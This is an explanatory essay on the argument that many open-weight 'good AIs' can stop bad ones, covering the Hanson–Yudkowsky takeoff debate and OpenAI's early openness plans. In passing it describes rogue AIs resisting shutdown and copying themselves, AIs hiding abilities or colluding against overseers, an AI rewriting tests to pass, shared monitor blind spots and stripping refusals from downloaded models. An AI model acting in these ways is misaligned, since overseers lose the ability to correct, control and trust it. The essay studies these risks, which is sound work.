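# The "Good AI Versus Bad AI" Argument for Open-Source AI, 2008–2026

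## What the argument claims and what it assumes

One reason advocates of open-source artificial intelligence give for letting anyone download and run advanced AI systems is safety. They argue that wide distribution protects people because the many AI systems in responsible hands will detect and stop the few that people misuse or that escape human control. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in early 2024 that if an AI behaves badly, through bad design or because somebody wanted it to, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down". He compared those AIs to police and armies.

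The good-AI argument is older than LeCun's wording. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated one of its premises in 2008, OpenAI's founders offered a version of it in 2015, and it came back in a dispute over American AI policy in the summer of 2026. The argument combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone can download its weights. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, retrain it on new material (fine-tuning) and share the result. "Open source" is the more common name, but strictly it also implies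 that the developer publishes the training code and data under a permissive license, which Meta does not do for Llama.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. People who use Anthropic's Claude, for example, send requests to the company, which can watch for abuse, close an account or fix a flaw for every user at once. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses these controls over the copies people download. It cannot recall them or make anyone install an update, and users can train away the model's refusals. The public can still pay to use a closed model, but the developer can withdraw access.

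Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that an AI does because its user wants it to. For example, a criminal might retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing harmful requests, then have it write malware.

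Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the small example of a programmer who asks an AI to solve a problem, and the AI rewrites the tests that check the solution so that they are easier to pass. Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) compares the difficulty to that of writing a contract. One party can never spell out everything it wants from the other, and if the other party is very capable, it may follow the letter of the instructions while defeating their purpose.

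At the far end of misalignment is the rogue AI, which acts outside the control of anyone responsible for it. Bengio describes one way this might happen. Staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so an AI might come to resist being shut down, and then copy itself onto other computers and look for electricity and other resources. (Bengio also applies "rogue AI" to a dangerous system that a person has deliberately set on harm, which is misuse in the sense above.)

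LeCun offered good AIs as the answer to both dangers, bad design and bad intent. The two make quite different demands on the argument.

### Unipolar and multipolar worlds

A world is unipolar if one AI or its owner dominates, and multipolar if many actors share power. Today's AI industry is multipolar, with several American companies ahead and several Chinese ones close behind. It would become unipolar if one company's AI learned to improve itself, made years of progress in weeks and used that lead to shut out every rival.

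The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the extreme case a singleton, meaning a single decision-making power at the top of the world that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could also contain many kinds of independent agents, so the number of AIs doesn't determine whether a singleton exists. For example, a million copies of a model controlled by one company are still one power.

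Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve problems that rival powers cannot, such as arms races. But if it went bad, nothing outside it could limit the damage, no competitor could overtake it, and people would have nowhere to emigrate: "All the eggs are in one basket." The good-AI argument applies that worry to AI. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) addresses a standing objection that many AIs also mean many points of failure, and that many interacting systems are harder to oversee than one well-understood system. The paper replies that distributed systems such as the internet and the immune system are known for resilience, though it grants that decentralization alone guarantees nothing.

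### Six premises

Written out in full, the good-AI argument needs all of the following to be true, or near enough.

1. No AI gets so far ahead that the others cannot resist it.
2. Well-intentioned actors hold most of the capable AI.
3. With comparable AI, defense can stop attacks in time.
4. The defenders' AIs do what their owners intend.
5. Good AIs neither join bad ones nor fail together with them.
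6. Published weights help defenders in ways that controlled access could not, and by more than they help attackers.

LeCun defended the first premise in the TIME interview by calling it preposterous that someone might switch on a gigantic computer and see it take over the world minutes later. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence would help against a rogue one. He worries that they might not be comparable, because somebody could find a better algorithm and run it on the huge computing resources that already exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of powerful AI, notes that a small early lead might compound into a much larger one, but treats it as deeply uncertain whether any country could gain a decisive advantage this way.

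The second premise is about who holds the capable systems. LeCun supports it by arguing that openness speeds up progress for society in general, "so that the bad guys always trail behind". In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio reports and rejects a simpler version, that good AIs would win because there are more good people. That version also has to assume that good people have most of the computing power, which they may not, even if they are the majority.

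Even a large majority may not be enough if attacking is much easier than defending. The offense–defense balance is the usual term for how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or repair the harm. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology, in which a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. The third premise says "in time" because a cure that arrives after an epidemic is a poor defense. Bengio and colleagues regard the overall offense–defense balance for AI as unsettled.

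"Good AI" can mean an AI with a good owner or an AI that behaves well, and LeCun's slogan conflates the two. The second premise is about the owners, and the fourth is about the AI's behavior. LeCun supports the fourth by arguing that AI systems will be "subservient to us" because people set their goals and nobody would build in a wish to dominate. Bengio replies that an owner's goodwill may not be enough to guarantee how the AI acts.

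The fifth premise can fail in two ways. First, AIs that are supposed to act separately or check one another may collude against their overseers' wishes. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) lists both collusion and competition among the things that several advanced AIs might do. Second, AIs may share a flaw without coordinating. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of AI monitors built on one underlying model and finds that they share its blind spot. However many copies are added, removing the blind spot requires monitors that observe in really different ways.

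### Many AIs without published weights

If the first five premises are true, a world with many capable AIs in different hands has a defense that a world with one dominant AI lacks. But those premises alone don't show that AI weights should be available to download. Half a dozen companies could keep their weights private and rent access to everyone, and good AIs would still be plentiful.

Bengio's 2023 essay is the clearest example of accepting that good AIs could defend against bad ones while rejecting the case for openness. He proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories, spread over several democracies, to build AIs that could defend humanity against rogue ones. The laboratories would share their progress with one another, so if one of them produced a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, that AI would face several good AIs at least as capable. This is nearly the same as LeCun's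 picture, except that Bengio wanted to keep the defensive methods and any advances in capability confidential. He expected rogue AIs to be built from the latest published research, and he thought an AI with internet access could read about the defenses and design around them.

The case for publishing weights therefore rests on the sixth premise, which compares publication with controlled access and defenders' gains with attackers' gains. One form of controlled access is trusted access, in which a developer gives a powerful closed model to vetted defenders and withholds it from the public. Both comparisons are needed because publication can help defenders more than trusted access does and still lead to more successful attacks. Suppose a new model can help find 100 flaws in widely used software. Under trusted access, defenders repair 80, and attackers, who lack the model, exploit 2 of the remaining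 20. If the developer publishes the weights, more defenders join in and they repair 90, but attackers also have the model and exploit 8 of the remaining 10.

If the attackers already have an equally good model, stolen or downloaded from another developer, and find flaws at the same rate of four in five, publishing halves the number of flaws they exploit. They exploit 16 of the 20 remaining flaws under trusted access, but 8 of the remaining 10 after publication. The effect of publishing therefore depends heavily on what attackers would have had anyway. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatory companies and organizations, argues on this basis, assuming that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparable models. Bengio and colleagues call the extra danger from a release its marginal risk, and warn that a series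 of small increases can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable.

The apparent benefits of openness in ordinary software may not carry over to AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers relative to defenders. They draw on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing code tends to help defenders because flaws are hard to keep secret and disclosure prompts programmers to fix them. An army has no such reason to publish a map of its land mines, since it would learn little from outsiders. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that open-sourcing AI helps attackers more, relative to defenders, than open-sourcing software does.

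### Which premises matter for which danger

The second, third and sixth premises matter most when the argument is applied to misuse. The attacker is a person with an obedient tool, so the outcome depends on who has the better tools, whether defense is feasible, and what publication adds for each side. The first premise matters less here, unless the misuser is a government or company that leads the field. The fourth still matters because defenders must be able to rely on their own systems. The relevant half of the fifth is shared failure, because an attacker who finds a way past one popular model can use the same method against everyone who depends on it.

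When the threat is a rogue AI, the argument depends more on its first, fourth and fifth premises. Having many decent owners helps little if their AIs do not reliably follow them. If developers train most AIs by similar methods, a flaw in those methods that made one AI go rogue could also affect the AIs that good people use to defend against it.

The third premise also becomes harder to meet, because a rogue AI may not fear what people fear. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary who weighs threats and changes course to avoid punishment, and doubts that an uncontrolled AI would do so. Bengio similarly argues that states and terrorists hold back from using germ weapons partly because an epidemic could kill them too, a reason that would not apply to an AI bent on eliminating humanity. As for the sixth premise, published weights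 let many more people study how models go wrong, but also run them where no developer can switch them off.

### Other arguments for openness

Three other arguments often appear alongside this one but don't depend on good AI stopping bad AI. The simplest is about cost. According to Bengio and colleagues, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Published weights let universities, small firms and poorer countries build on such models without paying to train their own. Bengio and colleagues add that for models too weak to be dangerous, benefits like these may outweigh the extra risk of release.

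LeCun's main argument in the TIME interview was cultural. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thinks no single company on the American West Coast could serve every language and set of values, just as no such company could have written Wikipedia. *Trust Issues in AI*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, gives the example of SEA-LION, an open-source model that the government of Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION would be worth having for its language coverage even if it did nothing to stop hackers.

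The good-AI argument is most easily confused with the argument about corporate power, since both favor spreading AI widely. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun warned that keeping AI under lock and key would leave a few companies in control of what everyone reads. Critics of open weights often share this concern. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists the concentration of power as a catastrophic risk in its own right, and he concedes in his 2023 essay that restricting open-source distribution could make it worse. But the corporate-power argument relies on ordinary competition, in which customers can leave and rivals can build their own systems. Competition could limit corporate power even if good AIs were useless at stopping bad ones, and a government could also limit that power by other means, such as antitrust law or public oversight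 of the laboratories.

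## Whether one AI could pull far ahead: Hanson against Yudkowsky

The good-AI argument assumes that no AI gets so far ahead that the others cannot resist it. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in late 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. Their subject was takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, rather than open-source AI.

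Yudkowsky predicted that takeoff would be fast and local. It would take weeks or hours, where others expected years or decades, and a single AI would go through it more or less alone, ending up far more capable than anything else in the world. The debaters called this "foom". Hanson doubted the speed, but he said his main objection was to locality. If thousands of AIs improve together at a tremendous rate, life may become very strange, but none of them would necessarily be able to overpower the rest.

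### How one AI might run away

Farming, writing and science each made later inventions easier, but people invented them all with roughly the brain that evolution had already given them. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to program would break this pattern. Suppose someone gives it the ordinary programming job of finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory runs on the old algorithm. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself, and a slightly more capable AI then starts on the next job.

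Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. An owner who spends the $10 interest every year has collected $30 after three years, and the total grows linearly, y = mt. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest earns interest on the interest. Growth then depends on the current total, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Science already compounds somewhat like this, because knowledge helps people find more knowledge. If the minds doing the science improve too, Yudkowsky expected growth faster than exponential. In one of his toy models, computers do the research that improves computers, dy/dt = e^y, and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at the finite time C. He did not take the infinity literally, and he doubted that equations like these could describe a real AI's path. He used them to argue against extending old growth curves into a period with a new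 feedback loop.

The feedback from self-improvement can also die out. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, might become 50% faster when run on its own code and then find nothing more to improve. Eurisko, an early AI program that could rewrite some of its own problem-solving rules, improved a little and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average but grows on its own if each releases 1.0006. He thought a self-improving AI would similarly either stall or explode, since growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly.

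Yudkowsky drew his evidence that returns do not diminish quickly from evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, not a hundred times, and the later steps in human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. This is some evidence about blind selection working on brains, but much weaker evidence about engineers or AIs working on software.

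The speed of computers makes the timescale less absurd than it sounds. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while a 2 GHz processor can perform around 10^15 sequential operations in a week. An AI might also find a lot of extra computing power it could take, for example from poorly defended machines on the internet.

Yudkowsky argued that other AIs would fall behind because AIs would have trouble sharing their improvements. In 2008 AI researchers were building systems with very different designs, and he could not imagine transferring what one system had learned to another. Even two copies of the same program would have trouble exchanging thoughts about apples if each had formed its own concept of an apple. Improvements to an AI's code would be no easier to transfer. Each AI would therefore keep its own gains, and those gains would compound.

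### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build ever better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small ones, and those accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because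 better tools had not given the team better brains.

Much of the dispute was about the roles of architecture and content. Hanson used "architecture" to mean the most important and least modular features of a system, and "content" to mean its many small, separable parts, including what it knows. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and most developers build to common standards, the whole industry can grow very quickly without one project pulling far ahead. To pull far ahead, a project would need many architectural discoveries in quick succession. Hanson imagined twenty, each doubling a system's power, for a total gain of 2^20, or about a millionfold, and thought even that would be nowhere near enough. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's guess at Jane Street that about ten insights would be enough, perhaps including only one or two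 important ones. Hanson replied that if some humans with improved brains lived in a forest, cut off from everyone else, ordinary humanity would still outcompete them because it has everything it has learned since language began.

Hanson also expected the barriers to sharing to fall. New technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge, as when steam cars gave way to a standard design, and improvements then pass easily from one maker to another. He interpreted the great growth jumps of the past in the same way. The ancestor of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival form without trace. Farming and industry had far less lopsided results, which he thought was mainly because information leaked, so others could see what worked and copy it.

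Yudkowsky's classification of these possibilities is useful for judging open AI. If the technological ground is smooth, no project pulls far ahead, even when all of them keep their work secret. If it is steep, a secretive project can compound its lead until it dominates, but not if the projects share their work, because the front-runner then accounts for only a small part of the progress. If the ground has cliffs, as Yudkowsky thought it did for AI, sharing does not prevent dominance, because the project that makes the next discovery gains the option of taking over, however open everyone was until then.

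Publishing AI models most supports the first premise where openness itself can stop one AI from dominating. But Yudkowsky argued that even a sharing arrangement could fail if a project withdrew, kept its new discoveries private and continued to watch everyone else's. A closed laboratory that studies published models and publishes none of its own is in much the same position.

Hanson, by contrast, worried that if powerful groups expected the winner to take everything, they would hoard their discoveries and race, which might make the expectation come true. He compared this to total war, which exists once a substantial group believes it does. Yudkowsky accepted that such beliefs could be self-fulfilling where conditions already favored that outcome, but he denied that they explained the danger from AI.

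### Law among many AIs

Hanson still expected many AIs to become more capable than people, but he relied on law, rather than the kindness of every AI, to protect humans. He argued that humans cooperate with strangers on an enormous scale partly because fighting destroys the resources both sides want, and partly because property rights and other institutions hold people to their agreements. AIs with conflicting aims would need similar institutions to keep peace among themselves. If some of them started killing or robbing humans, they would endanger the rules that protected their own property. Hanson also wanted developers to show that they could pay for the harm their AIs did, perhaps through insurance, as a neighborhood might require of pit bull owners. Insurers would then have a reason to test AIs for dangers and slow things down.

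In 2009 Hanson compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree looks for cheap goods, familiar people and protection from theft, and cares much less about how the inhabitants would answer a survey on their values. Picking a country whose people were weak or stupid would not help either. On this view, giving every AI the right values is harder and less necessary than giving them all a reason to obey a shared law.

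Yudkowsky first answered that an AI with an overwhelming advantage has no such reason. He illustrated the choice with a payoff of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking the universe. The argument from law among equals therefore can't establish the first premise, because it already assumes it.

Yudkowsky's other answer applies even if no AI gets ahead of the rest. He pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than to argue that AIs as a group will not outrun humans. The AIs could keep a system of law among themselves and exclude the "statue-slow" humans from it. Trade would not necessarily save people, because explaining a job to a slow and unreliable human and then checking the result may cost more than the work is worth. He also thought that human markets depend on an inherited sense of honor, which AIs might lack.

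Hanson replied that most economists would disagree about honor, at least for large-scale cooperation. He also thought it would be hard to exterminate one class of property owners while keeping everyone else's confidence in the institutions, and asked why an AI not specially designed to be friendly should turn out perfectly selfish. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection, that trading with the world economy is good but having it devoted to pleasing you would be far better.

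Hanson's case is weakest on whether the laws AIs need among themselves would also protect humans. Legal systems have often kept order among citizens while denying property to slaves or conquered peoples, so a society's need for law does not determine whom the law covers. If AIs could distinguish humans from AIs and agree to exclude humans from the law's protection, having many AIs would not protect humans.

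### What a lead is worth

How much a lead in months matters depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every T months and a rival trails by L months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). A six-month lead is therefore a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles once a year and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

| Capability doubles every | Lead of 1 week | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 6 months |
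|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.01 times | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.05 times | 1.26 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 1.17 times | 2 times | 64 times |
| 1 week | 2 times | about 20 times | about 67 million times |

A rival stays within a factor of two of the leader only if its lag is shorter than the doubling time. This is why Yudkowsky could worry about a lead of a single day. In an example of his that Hanson quoted back to him, the first state to run human-level researchers on a chip has them working at 100,000 times human speed after one hour and a million times human speed after two. Hanson found this "doubling in an hour" the hardest part to believe. If it did happen, a one-day lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million.

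Hanson did expect growth to speed up sharply, though. He thought past trends pointed to a jump, sometime in the next century, to a world growth rate roughly 100 to 1,000 times higher. Yudkowsky put the doubling time of the 2008 economy at about sixteen years, so the new doubling time would be between about six days and two months. Economic output is only a rough stand-in for an AI's capability, but even at the slower rate, a six-month lead would amount to a factor of almost nine. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends heavily on leaks and trade keeping the lag short.

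The formula also assumes that both sides are on the same growth curve, with one a little behind, which may not be true. Suppose two laboratories start level, each doubling its AI's capability once a year, and one finds a way to double every month and keeps it secret. Six months later, its AI is about 45 times as capable as the other's. But if the method leaks after a week, the gap may stay small even though growth has become extremely fast.

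Nobody knows how large a factor would let one AI overpower the others. A factor of 1.4 might be enough for a task with a sharp threshold, such as designing a weapon that nobody can counter.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

By the 2020s, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano was the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers his exchanges with Yudkowsky, most of them from late 2021. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. At the time, it was doubling about every 25 years. He still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

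His main reason was that useful inventions have slightly worse predecessors. He expected an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before one that is great at it, and one that helps a little before that. Developers have a strong incentive to use the weaker versions, so the effects should show up early. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month before, or an hour. He pointed out that a tiny design change can raise a neutron multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001, which makes a chain reaction grow instead of dying out. He added that regulators might delay useful products, and that an AI planning to resist its makers might hide its ability, so even smooth progress could look sudden from outside.

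They also disagreed about what the evolution of human intelligence implies for AI. The step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky took this as a warning that one more increase of a familiar size can cross a threshold. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily miss large gains in those abilities. AI companies, he argued, are always looking for useful abilities and would be unlikely to overlook a cheap change that made their products ten times better. The essay presents this argument as persuasive, and it is the better one when companies know what to measure, though it is less helpful for abilities that nobody is testing for.

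A gradual takeoff supports the first premise more in the short term than in the long term. While capability doubles every four years, a six-month lead gives an advantage of only 9%, and governments and rival laboratories can see what is coming. But Christiano was describing how very fast growth would begin. If doubling times keep shrinking to less than a year, the same six-month lead becomes a large advantage.

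### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored both men's predictions when GPT-4 was among the most capable models, and put Hanson somewhat ahead. AI designs had converged, first on neural networks and then largely on one type, the transformer. An improvement to transformers could help systems for speech, images and text, so progress in one project often helped another. Hanson had also put more weight on hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but the systems that succeeded needed enormous computing power. An AI that needs new data centers to grow will grow more slowly, and be easier to notice, than one that needs only a clever idea.

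Yudkowsky did better on two other questions. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and it came to little. He had also thought that emulations, which are scanned human brains running on computers, were slightly more likely than not to arrive before AI.

Commenters disputed some of the scoring. One objected that two language models still could not exchange what they had learned, except by training on each other's outputs, and another that developers mostly retrain from scratch. These are fair objections to the claim that AIs trade knowledge. They matter less to whether one AI could pull far ahead, because human researchers carry ideas between laboratories and anyone can copy a published model whole.

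Game-playing AI also gave mixed evidence. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. Hanson thought it was weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models are more general, and they learned from a large part of everything people have written, which looks closer to Hanson's view. None of these results shows what happens once AI does most of the AI research, which is when Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead.

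### The position in December 2026

No AI has pulled far ahead of the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models, and open-weight models are some months behind. If capability doubles about once a year, a lag of that length amounts to less than a twofold difference in capability. But the leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models may not show how far ahead any laboratory is.

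AI has also begun to do a substantial part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, one task after another, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At a share of 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. A doubling time of twelve months would fall to about nine months at today's share and to five weeks at 90%, and a six-month lead would grow from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 32. Research also has to wait for experiments and computing power, so the real speedups would probably be smaller. Still,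 a steady rise in AI's share could have modest effects for a long while and then very large ones, without any sudden discovery.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the laboratory saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

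The October account deserves more weight on speed because it rests on a measured trend, while the November account rests on an executive's judgment in an interview. Both could be true. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites some research finding that science has needed exponentially more researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate. AI may be supplying that extra labor at Google DeepMind, so it could be essential to the laboratory's progress while the trend line stays straight.

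## OpenAI's first plan to spread AI widely, and why it was dropped

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described AI as an extension of individual human wills that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. The same day, Ariel Conn (2015) posted a copy, *OpenAI Announced*, with the more cautious wording "as is possible safely".

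The founders explained their reasoning that month in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the main exchange. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether giving the technology away would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quotes Musk as saying in the same interview that the best defense against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

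This is the good-AI argument, made about eight years before LeCun's version in TIME. Altman made it look stronger than it was by comparing two extremes. A single all-powerful AI would also have been avoided if several laboratories had closed models of similar strength.

Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, but he was more guarded in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory to work toward "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", but he also expected a continuing discussion about which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The following March, Greg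 Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted two answers for a Wired fact checker, and Musk approved both. Brockman wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, but also that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

### Brin's rival AIs

The science-fiction writer David Brin had already worked out a more detailed version, which he calls reciprocal accountability. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* argues that thousands of years of moral preaching never restrained the worst kings and priests, but that setting powerful people against one another in markets, courts, elections and science partly worked. Brin (2026) still gives rival lawyers and rival businesses as models for AI. A lawyer looks for holes in the other side's case to win, and a company has a similar reason to expose a competitor's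 fraud, so neither has to be virtuous. While Altman's version needed most AIs to be good, Brin's instead needs them to gain from catching one another.

Brin admits that this would be difficult to set up. The AIs would have to be independent of one another, roughly equal, and rewarded for holding one another to account. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) suggests that the most capable AIs would need separate identities, because the parts of one giant system cannot be rivals. An AI that exposed a rival's faults might earn extra memory or processing power. One that grew large and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, which would keep any single AI from outgrowing its rivals. Brin expects some AIs to cheat, and he agreed entirely when a reader of his blog warned of an arms race and wrote that competitive games need rules and referees.

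Brin thinks humans would have some leverage in a world of rival AIs, because the AIs might want them as allies. People would fall for some AIs' tricks and need other AIs to warn them. He concedes that this sounds "iffy".

Foresight Institute's post *Mind Children* quotes an earlier Brin text on the idea and traces the idea back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. It also reports the futurist Michael Anissimov's objection that humans evolved over millions of years to care about belonging to a group, while an AI will not care unless somebody builds that in. The post replies that belonging to a civilization is so advantageous that a rational AI would join anyway. This is close to Hanson's argument from law and has the same gap, since AIs might want a civilization that leaves humans out.

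Brin welcomed OpenAI's founding because he thought transparency would keep AI research accountable. But OpenAI's plan only partly met his conditions. Giving everyone the same code makes their AIs more equal but less independent, and it gives no AI a reason to report another. Brin's scheme also needs a referee that can hand out computing power and split up an AI that has grown too big, so the referee would have to stay stronger than the AIs.

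### Alexander's argument against openness

Alexander published his essay six days after OpenAI's launch. In it, he imagines people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anybody can make from car parts and mail the instructions to every household. A small mistake in building it would blow up half the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

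He thought OpenAI was worried about the wrong person. Dr. Evil at least wants to control his AI. The greater danger was a Dr. Amoral, who simply wants to finish first and doesn't worry about whether the AI will stay under control. A careful Dr. Good might discover the principles of AI and hold off on building one until the safety work was done. But if Dr. Good publishes the principles, Dr. Amoral can use them at once. The argument needs four premises:

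1. Takeoff is fast, so whoever finishes first may leave no time for anyone else to respond.
2. Making an AI safe takes longer than making it work.
3. Somebody with enough computing power will skip the safety work.
4. The published material is enough for that person to finish first.

If all four premises are true, the least careful person sets the pace of development. The premises are all empirical, and nobody could have settled them in 2015. As evidence for a fast takeoff, Alexander pointed to evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. On the difficulty of safety, he argued that tests on an AI about as smart as a cow might reveal little about how it would behave once it was smarter than people. Google can fix map software that directs drivers off a cliff, but a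 sufficiently powerful AI might resist being fixed. The third premise is hard to reject if anyone can get the material, because it requires only one reckless person.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control. His example of fast progress was an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun. No AI has yet improved that suddenly, which so far favors OpenAI's founders on the speed of progress.

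Alexander also made the value judgment that extinction is far worse than one company having too much power, and he doubted that openness was needed to prevent the latter. If a company's power grew slowly, the government would notice and step in before the company could overpower it. If it grew too fast for the government to react, that would be a fast takeoff, in which openness would be dangerous. This is a good reply to the fear of a runaway company, but it is much less reassuring about a government that uses AI against its own citizens, because Alexander relied on the government to step in.

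Bill Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) answered that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, a careless person with the plans could not simply switch it on. Hibbard was right that the leading models would be very expensive to train. But his point applies better to published research than to published weights, which are already trained.

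### "Yup"

OpenAI's leaders received Alexander's essay from Demis Hassabis, head of Google's competing AI laboratory, DeepMind. He emailed Musk the link on January 2, 2016, and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Earlier releases of the email blacked out Hassabis's name, but a court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows it.

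Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarized Alexander's argument accurately and disputed none of it. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

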